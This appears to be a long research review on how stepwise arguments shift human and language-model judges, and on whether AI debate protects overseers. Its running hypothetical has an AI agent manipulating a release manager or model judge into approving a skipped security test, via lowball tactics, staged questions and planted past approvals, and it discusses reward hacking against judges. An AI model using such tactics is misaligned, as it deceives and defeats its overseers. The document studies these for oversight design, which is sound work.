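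People who agree to a price may accept a higher one later because they feel committed to the purchase, feel obliged to the salesperson, or worry about looking cheap or insincere if they back out. The evidence doesn't clearly separate these explanations. In two experiments the effect shrank or disappeared when someone else announced the higher price, which suggests that obligation to the original person matters. People also complied less often when the researchers interrupted them before they could say yes aloud to the first price.

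Large increases seem to stop the tactic from working. In one study, researchers wanted people to give $2 to a cancer charity. When they asked for $1.50 first and then added 50 cents, 40.5% gave the full amount, compared with 26.3% of people they asked directly for $2. When they started at 50 cents, only 10.8% did. Burger and Caputo found a similar pattern across the few studies that allow the comparison, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

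To use this tactic, the company's agent would ask the manager to approve the release and only then tell her that it had skipped the security test. She might hesitate to reverse a decision that colleagues had already heard about. But she may well object if she considers the missing test a serious omission, so a more careful agent would start with a smaller one. A company could prevent most uses of this tactic by making every approval lapse when its terms change.

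### Granting a favour and believing a claim

These experiments measure what people agree to do. Someone may put up an ugly sign out of politeness without changing her mind about anything, and her decision isn't factually right or wrong. A judge, however, is supposed to accept a claim based on whether it is true.

A rise in agreement after a few accepted steps is a sign of bias only if it is larger than the steps justify. If the manager accepts that an update touches no login code, she should become more confident that it is safe, because the first claim is evidence for the second. In the sign experiment, by contrast, nobody had learned anything about whether the sign belonged in their yard.

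The two kinds of decision overlap when a judge's answer triggers an action. A manager who ticks "approved" is expressing a belief, but she is also doing what the agent and her colleagues want. She may doubt the claim and tick the box anyway to avoid seeming difficult. If researchers record only the tick, they will wrongly count her as persuaded.

### The Socratic effect

In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire published research that dealt more directly with belief. He asked students to rate how probable various statements were. Some of the statements formed arguments, with two premises and a conclusion, but he scattered them through a questionnaire. When the students rated the statements again about a week later, their answers were more logically consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections. McGuire called this the Socratic effect, after Socrates' habit of changing people's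 minds by asking questions.

He also gave students messages that argued for a premise without mentioning the conclusion. Their belief in the conclusion tended to move in the same direction, but by less than consistency required. So a persuasive step can affect a conclusion that nobody has yet stated, and an agent can start to change the manager's view of the security test before mentioning the test.

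Robert Wyer later expressed consistency of this kind as an equation. For a step A and a conclusion C, a consistent person's probabilities satisfy:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C, if A is true) + P(not A) × P(C, if A is false)

Suppose the manager is 90% sure that the changed files contain no login code. She gives a 70% chance that skipping the test is safe if she is right about this, and 10% if she is wrong. These answers imply a 64% chance that skipping the test is safe. If she says 30% when asked directly, her answers are inconsistent. She can fix this by raising the 30% to 64%, or by deciding that the absence of login code is weaker evidence of safety than she thought and lowering the 70% to about 32%.

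The equation doesn't determine which number she should change. If she has good evidence that similar updates usually fail the test, she should reconsider the 70%. A series of questions that makes her beliefs more consistent can therefore move her towards or away from the agent's conclusion. If the agent asks only about the steps in its argument, and never about her reasons for doubting the conclusion, she is more likely to move towards it.

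Kardes and colleagues (2001), in *Down the garden path*, found the same effect in beliefs about products, which became more consistent when people reported them repeatedly, especially if they didn't know the brand well. A judge who knows little about a subject may likewise start with inconsistent beliefs and make them more consistent as the questions continue. But people may also have answered more consistently just because they read the questionnaire more carefully the second time, without changing their beliefs.

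Another of their experiments compared two ways of arranging an advertisement's argument. A vertical argument is a chain, in which each claim supports the next. A horizontal one gives several separate reasons for the same conclusion. People resisted the horizontal arguments more. At least in advertising, then, people seem to resist chains less, even though chains are more fragile. Perhaps they look for a fault in each separate reason but stop questioning a link in a chain once they have accepted it.

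### The order of moral cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) tested philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of moral cases, in an order that varied from person to person, and then said whether they accepted general principles about the difference between the cases. Philosophers might seem hard to influence through the order of the cases, because they spend their careers checking whether principles fit particular cases.

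One pair concerned a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can stop it by pushing a man into its path, which kills him. In the other, the bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Many people think pushing the man is worse. The doctrine of double effect would explain why, since it holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

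The order of the cases affected how people judged them, and the effect was about as large in philosophers as in the other groups. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly than they otherwise would, so the two cases look more alike. A philosopher who has just judged both cases alike has less need for a principle that separates them, and the order also had a substantial effect on which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

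This is a better model of a staged argument than the road sign, because the philosophers moved from particular judgements to a general claim, and the order of the judgements influenced which claim they accepted without anyone having to persuade them. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the order effects on their judgements, and philosophers who considered themselves experts on the issue were no less susceptible.

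Still, the researchers compared one order with another, but not with asking about the principle before any cases. Philosophers also disagree about whether the doctrine of double effect is true. The results therefore show that the order of the cases can change people's conclusions, but not that it leads them to false ones. A company that uses several reviewers could give them the same steps in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, the company would know that at least some reviewers were responding to something other than the evidence.

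### Misconduct that gets worse slowly

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) had participants check another person's estimates of how much money was in a series of jars, knowing that this person gained from overestimating. The estimates rose gradually over many rounds for some participants and jumped all at once for others. Participants were more willing to approve inflated estimates when the increase was gradual, and the researchers attributed at least part of the difference to participants not noticing the change.

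The setting resembles the manager's in some ways, since she also approves a series of items from someone with an interest in the outcome. If she compares each item only with the one before, she could miss a gradual change even if she has no wish to be consistent or helpful. Comparing each item with the first would help. Dolinski draws a political parallel with new totalitarian regimes, which rarely demand extremely immoral acts at the start but increase their demands over time. But these regimes also used fear, so history can't show how much of the obedience came from the gradual increase.

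In experiments by Levari and colleagues, however, participants grew stricter about ambiguous research proposals as clearly unethical ones became rarer. The two findings are compatible because the items in the earlier case steadily got worse, while here the bad items became less common. But together they show that "small steps" is too vague a description to predict how a judge's standard will change.

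The evidence from Gino and Bazerman's 2009 paper also needs independent confirmation before it can carry much weight. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies committing misconduct.

### Belief recorded after every turn

Most persuasion experiments measure belief only before and after a conversation, so they can't show whether opinions move steadily or all at once. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also measured it during the conversation. People in the United States talked with OpenAI's GPT-5, which argued against their initial position. After each of its messages, they rated their agreement with the disputed statement from 0 to 100.

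The most detailed results come from 84 conversations about the statement "Social media are making people stupid." The model sent four messages in each conversation. The researchers had told it to keep them short and had allowed it to lie. Most participants agreed with the statement at the start, so the model usually argued against it.

Moore and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort the 84 people into two groups by how their ratings had moved. By the end, the average rating had moved only about 4 points towards the model's side in the first group, of 44 people, and about 44 points in the second, of 40 people. The second group shifted a lot early on, then moved part of the way back and settled. Neither group moved steadily towards the model's side with each message.

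People fell into two groups partly because the researchers set the method to produce exactly two. They acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall, and that they would need more data to distinguish subtler patterns. People who started with stronger agreement were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot, perhaps because they had further to go. The early rise is an average, so some individuals may have changed their minds later.

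Asking the questions may also have affected the result. A person who has just typed "70" may not want to type "30" a minute later, and Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can encourage people to settle on an answer. These participants had also rated several related beliefs before the conversation, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. McGuire's findings suggest that rating those beliefs could by itself have made their opinions more consistent.

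Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models are poor substitutes for human participants, which limits how far researchers can avoid these problems by testing staged arguments on simulated people. When the persuader only repeated that a statement was true or false, the models playing its audience changed their ratings more, on average, than when GPT-5 made real arguments. One simulated person, who thought governments should not be allowed to censor the internet, barely moved after GPT-5's arguments but went from 3% to 92% agreement when the persuader kept repeating its claim. Language models react in their own ways to earlier parts of a conversation, so experiments on them can't settle how people respond.

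The human results give some reason to doubt that a judge's belief must rise a little with every message until she accepts something absurd. Half of the participants hardly changed their beliefs, and the others shifted but then moved back somewhat while the model was still arguing. But the participants knew from the start which statement was in dispute, and every message addressed it directly. They did not have to accept one claim before hearing the next, and the claims did not have to add up to a proof. The release manager, by contrast, answers nineteen questions about files before anyone mentions the security test.

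A similar experiment could test her position, with one change. Asking her after every step whether the update could skip the test would give away the conclusion, so researchers could instead divide the managers into groups, stop each group after a different number of steps, and ask about the test only then. Comparing these groups with managers who knew the conclusion from the start would show whether acceptance builds gradually, arrives suddenly, or disappears when someone says what the steps are for.

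## How language models' earlier answers affect their later judgements

Companies already use language models as judges to review code, moderate posts and mark exams. Suppose the company replaces its release manager with a model and asks it about each of the agent's twenty steps in a single conversation. The model bases each answer on the text of the conversation so far, which by the twentieth step includes its nineteen earlier yeses.

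A model that has accepted each step of an argument could accept the conclusion for any of three reasons. The steps may be good evidence for the conclusion, in which case the model should take them into account. The model may also tend to keep its answers consistent with earlier ones, whatever the evidence. Or it may defer to whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy when it leads a model to endorse a user's false belief. An experiment has to hold the evidence fixed to tell these reasons apart.

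### Changing one word

Marcus Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently*, from November 2026, measures how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next by changing a single word. Armstrong chose 120 examples of activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each category. For chess, they include whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. In each conversation, Armstrong asked a model two of these questions about the same example, inserted "Yes" or "No" as its answer to the first, and measured how likely it was to answer yes to the second.

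Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models on every pair of questions in both orders, for a total of 3,600 ordered pairs. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the inserted one-word answer, so that answer must cause any difference in what follows.

Armstrong calls the difference the coupling and measures it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no.

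coupling = log-odds of a second yes after "Yes" − log-odds of a second yes after "No"

Suppose a model is 60% likely to call chess physically demanding after answering "Yes, chess is a sport", and 40% likely after answering "No". The log-odds are 0.405 and −0.405, and the coupling is the difference between them, about 0.81. A positive coupling means the model is more likely to answer "yes" to the second question after a "yes" to the first than after a "no". If the two percentages were swapped, the coupling would be about −0.81.

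Log-odds can make a trivial change look large when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 99.9% to 99% gives a coupling of 2.31, almost three times that in the chess example, although the model would say yes almost every time in both cases. This matters for Armstrong's results on the 19 instruction-tuned models (those with extra training to follow instructions), because in about two thirds of the pairs used to evaluate them, the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer when asked that question alone. The probability of a yes changed by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in all but one model, a very small one, where it changed by 71 points.

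Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, had the same difficulty with one of these models, whose answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 question pairs. Human opinion is usually more divided, which leaves more room for question order to change the result. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Kang warns against treating a model's probabilities like the spread of answers in a poll without first checking that they vary enough.

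The survey setting also makes Armstrong's result harder to interpret. In the main experiment, the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult. Someone who calls chess a sport may well be more likely to call it physically demanding, so a model that links the two answers could be imitating a respondent correctly. This wouldn't justify a judge reviewing software in relying on its earlier answers, because they add no new evidence about the code.

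### One direction inside the model

A model represents each word it processes as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each question, Armstrong compared the point for an inserted "Yes" with the point for an inserted "No". The arrow between them is the question's commitment direction. The similarity between two questions' commitment directions predicted their coupling on examples Armstrong had set aside, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model.

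The arrows for all four categories also shared a component. To test whether this shared direction caused the coupling, Armstrong set every point's position along it to the average for ordinary text, which removed the information it carried. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. When Armstrong removed a random direction instead, at least 75% remained, so the result didn't come from damaging the model in general.

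The first version of this edit harmed some models' performance. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, it raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to 15 times its normal level and cut accuracy on a general knowledge test by 23 percentage points. Most of the damage came from changing the first token, the opening piece of text, which receives a large share of the attention in many models. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, the coupling still almost disappeared, but perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

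But the edit also changed answers to questions asked on their own. In 16 of the 19 models, at least 90% of these answers stayed the same, but in two others only 60% and 66% did. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no, as well as the trace of its last answer. Removing it could also eliminate consistency that a judge needs. For example, if a model finds login code in a file, that finding should still affect its judgements ten steps later. Armstrong did not test the edit on such tasks.

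### When an early yes makes a later yes less likely

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive. An inserted yes usually made the next yes less likely, contrary to the expectation that each yes would lead to another.

Some of this influence is reasonable. A person who has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable, and several of the questions compete in this way. But the meaning of the questions can't explain everything, because in one model the result depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. With the same questions, 12% of the couplings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were positive when it was told to answer as a survey respondent, and 81% were positive when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant.

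Armstrong traced the reversal to the way a model processes the second question. Adding the same push along the shared direction made a yes more likely for some questions and less likely for others. Between 0% and 21% of questions moved the opposite way in three base models, which had not yet had instruction training, compared with 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction training therefore seems to change how a model uses the trace of its earlier answer, but the experiment doesn't show why.

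So an agent can't assume that answering yes nineteen times makes a model more likely to answer yes again. With some models and prompts, it might make another yes less likely. The agent could find out by experimenting on a copy of the judge. A company that tested its judge under one set of instructions would have to test it again after changing them. Armstrong's conversations also contained only one earlier answer, and no one in them was arguing for a conclusion.

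### A run of earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested longer histories on tasks closer to the release manager's. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether online comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. They saw each item either alone or after 5 to 50 other items whose verdicts were 90% yes, 90% no or evenly split. The earlier items were separate pieces of code, comments or meals, so they gave little or no evidence about the next one.

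The most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of the comparisons, though chance will have caused some changes. The effect was about twice as large for items on which a model's verdicts had varied when the items were presented alone. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty, which is evidence against a pressure that builds a little at every step.

Temkit concludes that later verdicts tend to follow the most common answer in the history, and that this effect is stronger when that answer is no. Some of the paper's results conflict with this. The score for a mostly-no history is the change in the share of no answers. It was about −11 percentage points, which by that definition means fewer noes. When Temkit measured probabilities directly in two small models, both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories made a yes more likely. The study is therefore better evidence that earlier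 verdicts affect later ones than of the direction of the effect.

### Answers that a model takes to be its own

A model may also stick to its earlier answer when it is asked the same question again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The models then received advice, supposedly from another model, along with that adviser's accuracy, and answered again. In some conversations they could see their first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

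Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the first answer gave it no new information about the city in the question. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

Kumaran and colleagues could also calculate how much the advice should have changed a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 56%, which is still high enough for it to keep its answer. In the experiment, models gave opposing advice too much weight. A model judge could therefore be slow to withdraw a mistaken yes that nobody challenges, and also give up a correct yes too easily when challenged.

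In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, for example on whether breaking a promise is acceptable if it prevents serious harm. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, and told the model that this was its previous answer. They counted the model as committed if it now gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

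In three older models this happened 80% to 100% of the time. When the prompt said only that some people found the same position reasonable, the rates were 29% to 47%. GPT-4o committed in 91% of cases when the planted answer was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. In a further test on four models, the word "your" accounted for most of the difference.

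The five models that Wang and Koch class as newer committed much less often, at rates from 12% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max. We can't tell from this sample whether that is because they are more capable or because developers have trained them to resist this kind of pressure. All five were still more likely to adopt a position when it was presented as their own earlier answer than when it was presented as another AI's.

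Wang and Koch also tested whether the commitments lasted. After a model committed to the planted position, they gave it an argument for its original choice. Models still favoured the planted position in 26% to 86% of cases, but seven of the eight returned to their original choice more than half the time. The prompt also repeated the false claim about the model's previous answer, so some of this persistence may be a new response to that claim rather than an effect of the earlier commitment. GPT-5.4 committed in 12% of cases and persisted in 27% of those, so lasting commitments would amount to only about 3% of attempts.

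Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so in making these changes the models were wrong only about their own earlier answers. An agent that could write to a judge's record might exploit this by adding an approval that the judge never gave.

In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way to the position an argument recommended when it was one or two points away on the scale, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was at least four points away. An agent might therefore get further by asking for several small moves in turn than by asking for one large one. But Wang and Koch made only one request each time, so they didn't test whether a model that had moved two points would then move another two. In a smaller test with factual questions, the pattern mostly disappeared.

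### Long arguments and long reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of much longer contexts in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model for its position before and after an activity. In some tests, the model spent ten rounds either debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model or reading that model's attempts to persuade it. In others, it read long political texts or researched political subjects online. Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the model tasks in which its choice of action implied a position.

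The table gives the percentage of cases in which stated beliefs changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour.

| Model | After debate | After persuasion | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 |

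Grok 4, which did only the reading and research, changed its stated beliefs in 27.2% of cases after reading. Online research changed the models' stated beliefs less, by 1.7% to 10.8%, perhaps because the research agents kept short summaries instead of whole books.

The models' stated beliefs shifted early in the conversations, but their behaviour kept changing as the conversations grew longer. A company that checked only its judge's stated opinions could therefore miss later changes in what the judge approves. Geng and colleagues also cite evidence that multi-turn conversations can weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

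A model that hears a good argument for the other side should sometimes change its position, so these percentages don't measure error. In the debates and persuasion, the other model was openly giving it reasons to change. To test whether specific information caused the changes after reading, the researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political question. This did not consistently reduce the shift, and they concluded that a text's general slant mattered more than particular facts. However, they chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so they may have left relevant evidence in place.

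Models don't always change more as conversations get longer. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three older open-weight models strayed from a user's original goal. The distance levelled off within a few turns, and restating the goal usually reduced it. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested how well models track changes in a user's beliefs over many sessions. Models that adapted closely to the user tended to drift with them, while those that kept to the facts missed changes that the user had good reason to make. Neither study measured a judge's belief in a conclusion.

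### Deference and evidence

A model may accept a user's false claim to please the user or because it treats the claim as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, distinguished between these explanations in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

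The models followed the user more often than an unnamed third party, so deference to the user played some part. But they followed experts, reference works and search tools far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually gave the source's answer. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer also made little difference. If approval-seeking were the main cause, the models should have agreed with the user less when only the grader would see the answer.

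Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely a fault in a useful process, in which models give bare assertions too much weight. Making a model more stubborn therefore also makes it less likely to accept valid corrections. In a test that also included questions the models had got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestions came from a reliable source, and half of them were correct, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better if only deference is measured, but it also ignored most of the corrections it should have accepted. *BASIL* (2025) scores undue deference and justified changes of belief separately, by comparing each change with the one Bayes' rule would allow.

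### What a staged argument would use

A staged argument depends mainly on the judge building on claims it has already accepted. Once the model agrees that the changed files contain no login code, that claim becomes part of the text it uses to produce later answers. This is sound reasoning if the claim is well supported, but the model may also treat the claim as settled when only the agent's word supports it. Shapira and colleagues found that most models gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of a search tool's result as to the result itself. An agent that merely writes "the scan found no login code" might therefore persuade the judge almost as well as a real scan would.

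The judge's consistency with its earlier answers could help the agent mainly by stopping the judge from withdrawing a mistaken approval at step three when step fourteen casts doubt on it. It is a less dependable way to win new approvals, since Armstrong found that an earlier yes often makes a later one less likely. The judge's deference to the user matters even less, because the agent can present its steps as findings instead of opinions.

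None of these experiments used a series of steps that together entail a conclusion, so this ranking is an inference from simpler cases. Researchers could test it by giving copies of one model the same nineteen accepted steps, telling some copies that they had approved the steps themselves and others that a colleague had. Both groups would have the same evidence, so if the first group accepted the conclusion more often, the difference would come from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier answers.

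## How far an opposing debater protects the judge

Suppose the company brings in a second agent, Bob, and lets him speak after each step Alice puts to the human release manager. At step three, while Alice is still asking about invoices, Bob can say that she is building a case for skipping the security test. The manager then knows what Alice wants her answers for. She can ask what invoice layouts have to do with the test and watch how Alice uses the word "layout".

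Bob can give this warning without finding a flaw in the argument. He only has to guess Alice's conclusion, which should be easy if he has seen many such requests. But he could give the same warning about a sound argument, so the warning isn't evidence that the conclusion is false. A manager who stops listening whenever Bob names an unwelcome conclusion will also refuse safe updates. Hobbes would similarly have gone on disbelieving Euclid's theorem if he had shut the book.

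Bob can do more by attacking a weak step. If the argument needs all twenty steps, one good objection defeats it, so a long chain gives him more places to attack. For example, he can point out that older code will fetch the new logo from an outside server. He can also accept Alice's facts and explain them differently. Alice mentions that the files have caused no security fault in two years, which suggests that they are safe. Bob replies that nobody has edited them in that time, so the lack of faults is poor evidence about what an edit will do.

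To make either reply, Bob has to know something that Alice left out, and he can't name the weak link if the argument is obfuscated. He also has to give the manager something she can check, such as the line of old code that will fetch the logo. Otherwise she only hears one agent contradict another. Even when he gives her the line, she still has to check it herself.

### A better-informed critic and a judge who checks

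Elasky and colleagues found that both requirements applied when model judges assessed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 abstract pattern puzzles. A model stronger than the judges proposed a solution and argued for it. In debate, a critic (the same model in a different role) stated whether the solution was right and why. In open consultancy, the judge received only the proposer's solution and argument. The researchers wanted to produce labels of "right" and "wrong" that developers could use as rewards when training models on tasks with no answer key. The test problems did have an answer key, so the researchers could check the labels against it.

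Their score averages a judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10 points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. An opponent who helped the release manager in this way would stop some unsafe updates without holding up more of the safe ones.

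In each successful pairing, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the solution alone. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had little to contribute.

Judges in the successful pairings also did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. One unsuccessful judge, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67% to 82% of cases when it heard only the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic was present. It summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. Adding Bob could therefore make a manager less careful, if she starts comparing the two speakers' arguments and stops opening the files.

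Both requirements failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It also covered only five pairings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers left out the later rebuttals, 94% to 99% of the verdicts in the successful pairings stayed the same. A company might therefore get most of the protection from one independent critique, which costs less than a full debate. But these judges saw the whole solution from the start. In a staged argument, the flaw may not appear until step fourteen, so Bob would have to follow all twenty steps or speak after the last one.

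### Human judges who start out right

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 had mixed results for debate. Michael and colleagues found that people judged better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalls a model judge in another experiment that sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as training made the debaters better at winning. But when judges could see all the material themselves, they did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

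Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) separated judges who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and each consultant had an even chance of defending the false answer. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

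In 140 of the consultancies, the consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the true one. The judge kept the true answer in only 49.3% of these, which means consultants overturned about half of the correct answers they argued against. Consultants who argued for the truth did better, correcting 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong, so the truth had some advantage even without an opposing debater.

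An opponent reduced that damage. Among judges who were strongly confident in a correct answer at the start, 13.1% abandoned it after debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Among those with low confidence in a correct answer, the figures were 11.8% and 40.7%. Judges who started out wrong moved to the right answer about equally often in the two formats. The opponent therefore mainly helped people keep a correct answer, which is the protection the release manager needs. The evidence is weaker for the sceptical group, where final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. Each person also judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than 896 separate people would.

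Carro and colleagues avoided that last problem by giving each person a single session. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote ten disputed questions about each. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, over three rounds with turns of at most 100 words. People recruited online chose the statement they thought correct, read the debate, and chose again. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, two of which involved group discussion, so the results for people judging alone come from far fewer participants.

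Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 people being right, and the consultancy percentages with a group of 80. The debate judges finished about nine points ahead, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. Those judges also started ten points lower, so more of them had wrong answers to correct. The study is good evidence that debate helped these judges, but weaker evidence of how much more it helps than consultancy.

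Carro and colleagues asked another group of judges a question related to the one debated. For example, after reading a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the result was not significantly better than guessing. If a larger study confirmed the gain, it would suggest that judges had learned something about the subject and had not just picked the better speaker.

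Judges who felt surer after a debate were more often right. Of the judges who read a debate on their question, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A company could accept only the confident judgements, but about a quarter of them would still be wrong.

### Model judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to language models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma's result would make sense if it was summarising the two speakers instead of checking them, as gpt-oss-20B did in Elasky and colleagues' study, but Carro and colleagues did not measure checking.

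In other runs, the researchers told a model to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before debate to 8.1% after, while with a true belief it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief the model started with. A consultant raised its accuracy from 11% to 21% when the belief was false and cut it from 92% to 75% when the belief was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved after debate when given a false belief, from 3.5% to 20.2%.

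A model instructed to believe something may reject a good correction because it is following that instruction. The runs without such instructions are therefore a better guide to how a company's model judge would behave. Those runs are a reason to test each judge with and without an opponent, since the same debates helped one model and badly misled another.

### Rhetoric that nobody answers

Even when a judge hears both sides, the way a debater argues can affect the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit and another an innocent suspect. Each story had one ordinary debate and sixteen versions in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias in human judgement:

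- anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to information they heard early
- verbosity, which makes an argument longer
- jargon, which makes it sound expert
- fallacies, such as presenting two options as if there were no others

The researchers recruited 400 people, excluded 31 for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast, and analysed the remaining 369. Each person read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing the culprit. The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In a debate that would otherwise split judges evenly, that side would win about 59% of the votes. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own because each used only part of the sample.

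The shift helped whichever side used the technique, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. An honest debater could therefore use these techniques too. Their effects might cancel out if both sides used them, but Liu and colleagues never gave both sides a technique in the same debate.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. They tested each manipulated debate on six language models before showing it to people, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6-point effect is therefore larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce. It may be closer to what a trained debater would achieve, because training also selects for whatever moves the judge.

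A bigger limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers made each manipulated version by rewriting one debater's arguments and leaving the opponent's unchanged. If the accuser of an innocent gardener claimed that only the gardener or the cook could have done it, the opponent could not name a third suspect. In the verbosity versions, the manipulated side also gained an extra supporting reason, so part of the effect might be reasonable persuasion. The study is good evidence that having two sides doesn't cancel the effect of rhetoric, but it doesn't test how well an opponent can expose a trick.

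### Debaters trained against a judge

A debater in training can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that persuade its judge. Kenton and colleagues studied this by training a model to solve mathematics problems with only a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. This risks reward hacking, where a model earns high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Without an opponent, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts grew less related to whether the answers were right.

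The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic trained alongside it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the answer key as the reward. Debate closed about 45% of that gap, but this was only about two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

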